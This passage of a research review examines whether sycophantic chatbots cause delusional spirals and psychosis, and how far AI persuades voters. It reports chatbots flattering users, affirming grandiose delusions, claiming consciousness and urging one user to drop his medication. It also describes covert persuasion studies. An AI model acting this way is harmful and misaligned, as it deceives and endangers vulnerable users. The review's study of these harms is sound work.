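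She recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication. Her psychiatrist then stopped it and restarted the stimulant she took for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three months later, after sleeping little on a journey, she became delusional again and spent three more days in hospital. Pierre and colleagues call her illness "new-onset" because it was her first psychosis. But she had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and ADHD, and described herself as prone to magical thinking, so she does not meet the definition of a healthy adult used here.

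Two cases that The New York Times reported in 2025 are harder to classify. Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets before he asked it whether reality might be a computer simulation. He was upset after a breakup, but he and his mother knew of no illness that would explain a break with reality. The chatbot told him that he was one of a few souls sent to wake others from a false world. It advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, to take more ketamine and to have little contact with other people. People don't usually take anti-anxiety medication without a reason, so someone described as having "no history of mental illness" may still have had symptoms.

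Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, began by asking ChatGPT a question about pi, prompted by something his son was learning. Over three weeks and some 300 hours of conversation, he became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He had no previous psychiatric diagnosis, but he grew anxious and paranoid and hardly ate or slept. He asked ChatGPT many times whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He gave up the theory after he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true. His belief was not very fixed, since one good second opinion changed his mind. He may have been badly misinformed rather than ill, which would make his case more relevant to healthy adults.

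Other press cases involve much more obvious vulnerabilities. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes people with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or an earlier drug-induced psychosis. It also includes a 30-year-old autistic man with no earlier psychiatric incidents, who slept very little and exchanged more than 1,400 messages within 48 hours. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which drugs set off the mania, and the chatbot reinforced the delusions and contradicted medical advice.

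Press cases are a poor guide to how often healthy people are affected. A reporter has a better story if the victim was an ordinary person, and families may not know about earlier symptoms or may prefer not to mention them. However, some clinicians have also seen such cases in healthy people. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, and that some of them had no earlier mental illness.

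### Why a chatbot agrees with a delusion

The usual explanation for these spirals is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise users whether or not they are right. It is largely a by-product of training, because people often prefer to hear that they are right. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?*, developers often train a reward model, like the one in the British political experiments, to predict which replies people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce them.

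Sharma and colleagues found signs that users reward this behavior. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Sycophancy can also change suddenly when a company updates its model. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

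Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues proposed a path from everyday use to delusion in *Delusions by design?*, which draws on cases reported in the press. A user starts with practical tasks, and useful answers build trust. The conversations then turn to personal or philosophical matters and settle on one theme, such as a world crisis and the user's special part in solving it. Because the chatbot supports each new step, the user's beliefs drift further from what other people think, and finally the user acts on them. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that the 17 cases mainly involved people who had a spiritual awakening or a mission, believed the AI was conscious or divine, or fell in love with it.

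The Danish student's experience matches this path closely. A friend who heard about the Herd would probably have been alarmed by the second evening, whereas ChatGPT was available at any hour and kept discussing the subject. The chatbot may also have helped keep his mood high by copying his elated tone. In a mathematical model, even a perfectly rational user could spiral in this way.

But Morrin and colleagues worked backwards from cases that ended badly. Huge numbers of people start by using a chatbot for homework or spreadsheets, go on to ask it about their relationships or the meaning of life, and never become delusional. Their account describes how a spiral unfolds, but it doesn't predict who will enter one.

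### What happens inside the conversations

Chat logs give a better view of how these delusions develop than people's memories do. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a language model label them and checked a sample by hand.

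More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In 37.5 percent of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. It told one person, for example, that an insight was the sort of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". All 19 users treated the chatbot as conscious, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or be conscious. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages.

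The measure of sycophancy is broad enough to include summarizing what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the chatbots may have been just as flattering to millions of people who came to no harm.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tested whether agreeable chatbots influence users' delusions or only echo beliefs that would have grown anyway. It compared two statistical models on a similar set of conversations. In one, users' delusional messages made the chatbot more likely to endorse delusions, but the chatbot had no effect on users. In the other, the influence ran both ways. The two-way model fitted far better, with a test statistic of 2,988 where about 8 would have been significant. Chatbots also endorsed delusional ideas in 28.6 percent of their messages,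 compared with 15.3 percent for users.

This is good evidence that the chatbots helped the delusions develop once they had begun. It is weaker evidence that the chatbots started the delusions, because these users were not randomly assigned to a chatbot, and something outside the conversation, such as a week without sleep, could have made a user's messages stranger from one day to the next.

Newer models are better in some respects. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. But when *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through a delusional spiral, the chatbots still showed behaviors typical of these spirals. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) found that a long conversation history made some models more dangerous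 and others safer, and concludes that companies can prevent this failure. Tests that use only a short exchange would miss the difference between these models.

### Counting the people affected

Psychiatrists in the Central Denmark Region searched the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with its psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found them in notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers judged that the notes on 38 patients, or 0.07 percent of all patients, were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of these patients. Other problems included self-harm and eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their condition.

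Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the psychiatrists behind the search, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The records support his warning, but they cover only people already in contact with psychiatric services. They leave out people who became deluded and never saw a psychiatrist, and they can't be used to count the healthy users who remained well.

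Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a Vanderbilt University Medical Center search that covered 215,712 patients in mental health care. The researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them, or 0.013 percent. Both searches probably missed many cases, because doctors rarely asked about chatbots. The Danish student's doctors did not pursue the subject even when he raised it.

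Of the 28 patients in the Vanderbilt study, 17 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 patients with psychosis who used chatbots without apparent harm. A safeguard that protected only people with a known psychotic disorder would have missed most of the 28. But patients in a first episode were not necessarily healthy when the conversations began. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study, reports that the chatbot amplified distorted ideas that 18 patients already had, and that it seemed to set off symptoms in previously symptom-free people in only three cases.

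Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports from people who had come forward to report harm in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. A support group, the Human Line Project, had collected the reports online. Clinicians found clear signs of delusional beliefs in 102 of them. Only 32.4 percent of all the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 5.9 percent mentioned a psychotic disorder, which suggests at first sight that most of these people had been healthy.

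Relatives, friends and partners wrote about half of the reports, and their form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so the full set of reports can't show how many people had one. Among the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 54.7 percent had a psychiatric diagnosis, well above the 29 percent benchmark for the general population, and 8.4 percent had a psychotic disorder. Still, nearly half of this group mentioned no diagnosis. Because people chose whether to report, these shares can't be applied to everyone who is harmed.

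### Signs of trouble among ordinary users

Chatbot companies can see far more conversations than any hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people.

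The estimate doesn't show what caused the signs. People with schizophrenia use chatbots too, and some write about their symptoms as they would in a diary. OpenAI also points out that detection errors matter a great deal when a condition is rare. If 100 out of a million users were psychotic and a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, it would flag about 1,000 healthy people, ten times the number who are ill.

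Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at the AI company Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed an elaborate story of persecution. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the distortion had happened. These are shares of conversations, not users, and one person developing a delusion may have dozens of conversations. The researchers also had no medical information about the users. They found that harmful patterns were more common when users appeared vulnerable, which fits the minority claim, but people in a passing crisis can appear vulnerable too.

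Surveys can ask users about their mental health directly. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* reports the answers of 846 young American adults who had used AI. A screening questionnaire about unusual experiences put 241 of them at elevated risk of psychosis and 605 at low risk. These are some of the statements they agreed with:

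| Statement | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI can reveal that I am a special, unique or powerful person | 68 (28%) | 53 (9%) |
| AI communicates things to me that only I can understand | 61 (25%) | 46 (8%) |
| I have discovered hidden or secret truths through AI | 43 (18%) | 22 (4%) |

People at elevated risk were three to five times as likely to agree. But 53 of the 121 people (44 percent) who thought AI could reveal that they were special were in the low-risk group, because that group was much larger.

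Agreeing with such a statement is very different from having a delusion. Some people may have meant only that a chatbot had raised their confidence. The survey also questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether AI gave people unusual ideas or whether people who already had unusual ideas talked to AI about them. In the elevated-risk group, 22 percent used AI several times a day, compared with 10 percent of the others.

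### How many people become psychotic anyway

Nobody knows how many healthy adults use chatbots heavily, or how many of them become ill who would otherwise have stayed well, so the rate of chatbot-caused illness in this group can't be calculated. The second number is especially hard to estimate because psychosis often begins without any chatbot use, usually in early adulthood.

A study of more than 12 million people in Ontario born between 1960 and 2009 shows how common psychotic disorders are (HealthDay, *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts*, 2026). Of those born between 1990 and 1994, 1.32 percent had been diagnosed with one by age 30 (2 Minute Medicine, *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*, 2026). If these diagnoses were spread evenly between the ages of 14 and 30, about 80 in every 100,000 people would receive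 one each year.

At that rate, about 8,000 of every ten million young chatbot users would receive a first diagnosis within a year, or roughly 150 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot in the weeks before, and some would have written to it day and night as they became ill, so many striking stories would appear by coincidence alone. The real number of similar cases is probably higher, since a count of psychotic disorders may leave out manic episodes like the Danish student's.

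By the same arithmetic, a real effect could easily stay hidden. If chatbots made another 500 of those ten million people psychotic each year, the number of new cases would rise by only about 6 percent. Health statistics change by more than that for other reasons. In Ontario, the yearly rate of new diagnoses among people aged 14 to 20 rose by 60 percent between 1997 and 2023, almost entirely before chatbots were in common use. One of the researchers considers drug use a leading possible cause, according to Scimex's *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations* (2026).

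### Hidden predisposition or illness in a healthy person

Psychiatrists who doubt that chatbots make healthy people psychotic think a careful examination would usually find a predisposition. Pierre and colleagues list many factors that press reports could have missed, including mild or undiagnosed disorders, a family history of psychosis, recent trauma, lack of sleep, and drugs, even caffeine. Their own patient's second episode supports this view, because it developed largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Delusions have long involved the technology of their time, so someone who would once have believed that the television was sending them messages may now believe this about a chatbot.

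The Danish student's recovery doesn't rule out a predisposition either. Bipolar disorder often begins with a single manic episode, and people with it can be well for years between episodes. Seven months of good health is too short to show that he doesn't have it.

But doctors looked for the usual risk factors in this man and found only a stressful few months. The log also shows ChatGPT confirming and extending his delusions week after week, so it did more than give them a subject. The timing of other cases also suggests that the chatbot played a part. Of the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI released a sycophantic update and a feature that let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. If predisposition alone explained the delusions, changes to the model should not affect the number of cases.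 But the timing may also reflect the growing number of people using chatbots and the survey's opening in August 2025, when those months were fresh in people's minds.

Morrin and colleagues found grandiose beliefs 1.7 times as often as persecutory ones, whereas persecutory delusions are the most common kind in psychosis generally. We would expect this pattern from a chatbot that flatters its users, even if it only shaped the delusions of people who were becoming ill anyway.

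Both sides could be partly right, because a predisposition and a trigger can work together. But the list of possible predispositions covers nearly everyone. Pierre and colleagues even include a willingness to suspend disbelief, which anyone who enjoys a novel has. If the Danish student had a predisposition that he, his family and his doctors could not detect, his case would be consistent with the claim that chatbots do not make truly healthy people ill, but the minority claim would still fail because nobody could have identified him beforehand as someone to protect.

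### A study that could decide

In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González), a co-author of Pierre's report describes three ways heavy chatbot use may be related to psychosis. It may be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. It may bring on psychosis in someone who would never otherwise have had it. Or it may make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or become more severe.

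To tell these apart, researchers would have to examine a very large number of people before any became ill, recording their diagnoses, family history, sleep, drug use and mild symptoms. A company would then give some of them, chosen at random, a less sycophantic version of its chatbot earlier than the others. This would be easier to justify than giving anyone a chatbot designed to be worse, and randomization would account for the possibility that people who are becoming ill seek out chatbots. Researchers who did not know which version each person had used would then follow everyone's health for several years.

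If equal numbers of people developed psychosis with the more and less sycophantic chatbots, sycophancy would have had little effect. Extra cases with the more sycophantic chatbot would favor predisposition if they occurred only among people who had warning signs at the start, but extra cases among people without such signs would show that it can make apparently healthy adults ill. If the group using the less sycophantic chatbot later had as many cases, the more sycophantic one would only have made the illness start sooner.

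The main obstacle is size. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly rates of new psychosis in the two groups, the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year is roughly

7.84 (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If the baseline rate is 80 cases per 100,000 people, the study would need about 29,000 people in each group to detect a doubling and about 540,000 in each to detect a 20% rise. It would need even more if it included only people without known risk factors, because fewer of them become psychotic. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough people, but it would need their consent to link their conversations to their medical records.

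The University of California, San Francisco and Stanford University have planned a smaller project that will make that connection for people who are already patients. It may reveal early warning signs in their chat logs and show whether the delusions or the heavy use came first. But it will not include people who had similar conversations and stayed well.

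## Why perfect reasoning does not protect a person who relies on a biased source

A user may not need any hidden weakness to fall into a delusional spiral. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who is an ideal Bayesian reasoner. She changes each belief by exactly the amount that the rules of probability require, given what she assumes about her source. A flattering chatbot could still make her almost certain of something false.

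### One round of conversation

The user wants to know whether a statement is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, but neither she nor the chatbot has this information. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so in 70 percent of such rounds.
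2. The chatbot privately collects some pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply reports a piece chosen at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The chatbot does not try to convince her of anything in particular. A fraction π of its replies are sycophantic.

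Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50 percent confidence that vaccines are safe and gave the chatbot two pieces of evidence per round. Each piece supports safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, and counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. They chose these settings arbitrarily, but report that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on them.

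### How flattery becomes certainty

The first user they simulated trusts the chatbot completely and takes every reply as impartial. Some arithmetic that is not in the paper shows what happens to her. A report in favor of safety is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are safe as if they are dangerous (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. A report against safety divides them by 1.5. If one side is ahead by *n* reports, her odds in its favor are

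1.5ⁿ to 1.

One report moves her only from 50 to 60 percent, but 12 more confirming reports than disconfirming ones take her past the 99 percent threshold. A lead of 11 gives odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9 percent, and a lead of 12 gives about 130 to 1, or 99.2 percent.

With an impartial chatbot, 60 percent of the reports favor the truth, so the chance that the falsehood ever leads by 12 reports is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became 99 percent sure of the falsehood. Such a chatbot confirms whatever the user says, so the opinions she happens to voice in the first few rounds determine what she ends up believing. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals into false belief were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

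Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, because invented evidence could mislead people even without flattery. It caused fewer spirals than the flattering chatbot at every value of π above zero. By the same kind of arithmetic, about 23 percent of users would reach 99 percent certainty in the falsehood within 100 rounds if all its replies were random. Flattery causes more spirals because its errors all follow the user's latest opinion, while random errors partly cancel out.

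### Misleading someone with true facts

Chandra and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, stopping chatbots from inventing things. Their chatbot reported only true evidence but, when it flattered, chose the piece that best suited the user's opinion. It resembles a chatbot that searches the web and cites real sources but is rewarded in training for pleasing people.

Such a chatbot can usually report evidence that supports the user's opinion. If she voices the false opinion, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two pieces supports it, although only 40 percent of all the evidence does. If she voices the true opinion, the chance is 84 percent (1 − 0.4²).

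The truth has an advantage, but a chance run of reports supporting the falsehood can reverse it. If the chatbot always flatters, then once reports for the falsehood outnumber reports for the truth by three, the user is 77 percent sure of the falsehood and usually says so. The next report then has a 53 percent chance of supporting the falsehood again. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a mathematical extension of the work by Chandra and colleagues, describes a similar situation in which a person's opinion may switch between two stable states, one of them delusional.

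Chandra and colleagues show most of their rates only in charts, but the trusting user's risk can be calculated directly from the rules of the simulation. The table gives her chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of the falsehood in a conversation with no time limit. The chances within 100 rounds are the same or somewhat lower.

| Share of replies that flatter | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
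|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

Truthfulness helps a great deal, but a chatbot that always flatters and never lies is still almost 20 times as dangerous to this user as an impartial one.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out a similar mechanism and tested it on 557 people. They showed participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and a chatbot then showed them another example. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. The chatbots in the groups below were supposed to show only examples that fit the real rule, except for the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about which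 examples to choose.

| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot grew more confident, although 94 percent of them were wrong. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.1 and random numbers could not. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating, so that group's large fall in confidence is less certain. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the game lasted only about five minutes and that participants did not care about the answer.

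Their mathematical result explains how individuals can become surer while nobody learns anything. Let *d*₀ be the evidence people start with and *d*₁ an example that the chatbot generates as if a person's guess were true. If people pick their guesses in proportion to their beliefs, then for every hypothesis *h*,

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The group's average belief in each hypothesis does not change. But each person who keeps asking about the same guess becomes increasingly certain of it, because they mistake answers that reflect their guess for independent evidence.

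### When the user knows about the flattery

The trusting user reasons perfectly, but from a false assumption about her source. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a second user who knows exactly how the chatbot flatters, but not how often. She starts by treating every rate of flattery from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If the replies follow her opinions suspiciously closely, she infers that the chatbot is a flatterer and gives its reports less weight.

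Knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic greatly reduced users' risk of being misled. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the chart for these informed users runs only to 1.5 percent, while the one for trusting users runs to 60 percent. Informed users' risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 percent of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50 percent, the risk declined because constant flattery is easy to detect. A chatbot that flattered with true facts misled informed users more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect. Suspicion also kept informed users from learning the truth when they talked to a constant flatterer, as their confidence stayed near 50 percent.

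Chandra and colleagues compare this with a famous result in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

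If the investigation revealed everything, the judge would convict 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less informative investigation, which incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. Each of these 60 people has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for a conviction, so the judge convicts them all. She knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she has no better evidence.

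Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an informed reasoner has one firm protection: her beliefs after the evidence must average out to her belief before it. In their example, the judge starts out 30 percent sure that a defendant is guilty. After the prosecutor presents his evidence, she is 50 percent sure of guilt for 60 percent of defendants and certain of innocence for the other 40 percent, so the average is still 30 percent. The prosecutor can therefore exploit a low standard of proof much more easily than a high one. If the judge convicted only when she was 99 percent sure, he could get at most 30.3 convictions per 100 defendants (30/0.99), instead of 60.

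The same constraint explains the low rates among informed chatbot users. If a user's beliefs about the chatbot are accurate, she is wrong at most 1 percent of the times she becomes 99 percent sure of something. If she starts from even odds, she can therefore become that sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over the flattery rates she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues are right that informed users remain vulnerable, but most of the danger in their simulations comes from trusting the source too much. Someone who acts when she is only 60 percent sure, as people often do, has much less protection.

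### Warnings given to real people

Real users cannot calculate how a chatbot's replies depend on their own opinions. At best, someone warns them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behavior as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

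The warning banner made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who didn't see it, and no more willing to apologize or make amends. The banner may still have had a small benefit, of up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the warning applied to others, which would be consistent with the third-person effect. They also note that the banner did not change how understood and cared for people felt.

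A second experiment had a more encouraging result. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in political attitudes by 48 percent, but that figure is an average of percentage reductions. On a 100-point scale, attitudes changed by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, and the warning reduced this by 2.1 points, so the benefit may be closer to a quarter than a half. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable additional effect.

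The two results may differ because the chatbots took different sides. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot usually argued against the participant's opinion, so the warning gave people a reason to keep a view they already held. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot agreed with people, so they would have had to doubt themselves to heed the warning. Delusional spirals are more like the second case.

### Other sources, firm beliefs and the option to leave

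Chandra and colleagues call their ideal user an upper limit on how well humans can resist a sycophantic chatbot. This is a reasonable description of the informed user but not of the trusting one, because many real listeners watch for signs that a source is biased or ignore much of what it tells them. Real people might do better than the trusting user if they are stubborn, or worse if they enjoy flattery. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes that how often real people spiral is still an open question.

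The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot. Suppose she is already almost certain of the falsehood and talks to a truthful chatbot that always flatters. Out of every 100 replies, about 64 support the falsehood and 36 the truth, a balance of 28 in favor of the falsehood. Out of every 100 items from an unbiased source, 60 would support the truth and 40 the falsehood, a balance of 20 in favor of the truth. She would therefore need about 140 outside items to offset every 100 replies. She would need 500 if the chatbot could also invent evidence, but only 20 if it was truthful and flattered half the time. This assumes that she gives an outside item as much weight as a reply from the chatbot, which someone who has come to distrust her family may not do.

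The outcome also depends on how often the chatbot flatters. By these sums, if a truthful chatbot flatters in fewer than about 42 percent of its replies, most of what it reports supports the truth, even when the user is convinced of the falsehood, so a long enough conversation will tend to correct her. For a chatbot that can invent evidence, the limit is about 17 percent. Chandra and colleagues put the real rate at 50 to 70 percent, based on tests of leading models by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. But according to Batista and Griffiths, models in those tests gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7 percent of cases. A flattering chatbot could trap a convinced user at the first rate but generally would not at the second.

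A person's prior belief matters even more. A user who starts out 90 percent sure of the truth will become 99 percent sure of the falsehood in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, even if the chatbot always flatters, because she nearly always asks it to confirm something true. A user who starts out 90 percent sure of the falsehood will reach 99 percent in about 84 percent of conversations with a flattering but truthful chatbot, compared with 9 percent with an impartial one. The danger is therefore greatest for people who already hold a mistaken suspicion, which they may have picked up anywhere. Firm knowledge protects people less often than it might because, as Jones and colleagues note, they probably turn to AI mostly with questions they are unsure about.

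The user's isolation is partly a choice, and even starting a new conversation with the same chatbot may end it. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports a small test with simulated users. Recent models correctly criticized delusional claims presented on their own, but affirmed the same claims in the middle of a long conversation. Instructions to be honest worked for a few turns, and then the models drifted back to affirming the claims. If this holds more widely, the rate of flattery depends on what the user and the chatbot have already said to each other, whereas Chandra and colleagues assume it is fixed.

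People can also stop talking to a flatterer, whereas the simulated user always stays for 100 rounds. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users described sycophancy as irritating rather than harmful, which gives them a reason to leave. About 1.4 percent of the discussion in that study was about something like addiction, including emotional dependence on ChatGPT's approval. Flattery may also make conversations with other people less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as evidence that the agreeable one lowers people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. A user who reacts this way may gradually give up the conversations most likely to correct her.

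## From single conversations to whole populations

In most persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to talk to an AI, whereas people who fall into delusional spirals choose to spend hours with a chatbot. These experiments show what AI can do to someone who is listening, but not how many people would listen without being paid.

Skeptics generally don't dispute the laboratory results, but argue that people seldom choose to discuss politics with a machine that is trying to change their minds, and that nobody has yet seen AI change the opinions of a whole population. They may well be right. But if AI fails to persuade the public only because few people have these conversations, we learn little about whether healthy minds resist manipulation.

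### Voters before an election

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots in a more realistic setting, the run-up to national elections, in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to the think tank AEI. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports larger shifts of roughly 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections.

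AEI notes that the 3.9-point shift was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, but those advertisements had only small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context…*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. The effects were small for Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, in battleground states and elsewhere.

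Comparing separate experiments is risky because the participants and questions differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) avoided this problem by testing chatbots and a campaign video in the same survey. Both argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. The chatbots raised the share of people who agreed by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5, making the chatbots about one and a half times as effective. However, the conversations also required more attention than the video, which lasted a minute or less.

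In the same experiment, instructing chatbots to focus on information made no clear difference to their persuasiveness across all the models. The instruction seemed to help some models slightly, but it made GPT-4.1 much less persuasive, reducing its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. These results cast some doubt on the idea that chatbots persuade best by supplying as many facts as possible.

The referees who reviewed the election study for *Nature* questioned what the shifts meant. Someone whose support for a candidate drops from 100 to 98 will still vote for that candidate. People who agree to chat with an AI may be more open to new arguments than other voters, and nobody measured whether participants voted differently. About a third of the effect remained after a month. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbot made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate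 but didn't change their view of their own candidate.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use with a required, openly persuasive conversation. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

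Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

This is the best evidence so far that survey experiments overstate how much chatbots change political views in daily life. It doesn't show that the participants were resistant to persuasion, though, because those randomly assigned to the open conversation readily changed their views. The covert chatbot could argue only when someone brought up an economic policy, which most people probably rarely do. An argument slipped into a conversation about something else may also be weaker than one that has a person's full attention.

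The finding may not extend to subjects people often discuss with chatbots, such as their health, purchases or relationships. A chatbot with a hidden interest in selling a product would get far more openings than one with a hidden interest in economic policy. The chatbot in the bookshop experiment had an opening in every conversation, because customers had come to choose a book.

It is also hard to know whether small effects add up over years. If Kalla's three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, which is larger than the covert effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the estimate more precise. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short partisan news article or video could last up to a week, but concluded that an experiment able to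 detect the buildup from repeated exposure would need an unrealistic number of participants. Chatbot companies are among the few organizations with enough users to run such an experiment.

### The problem of getting attention

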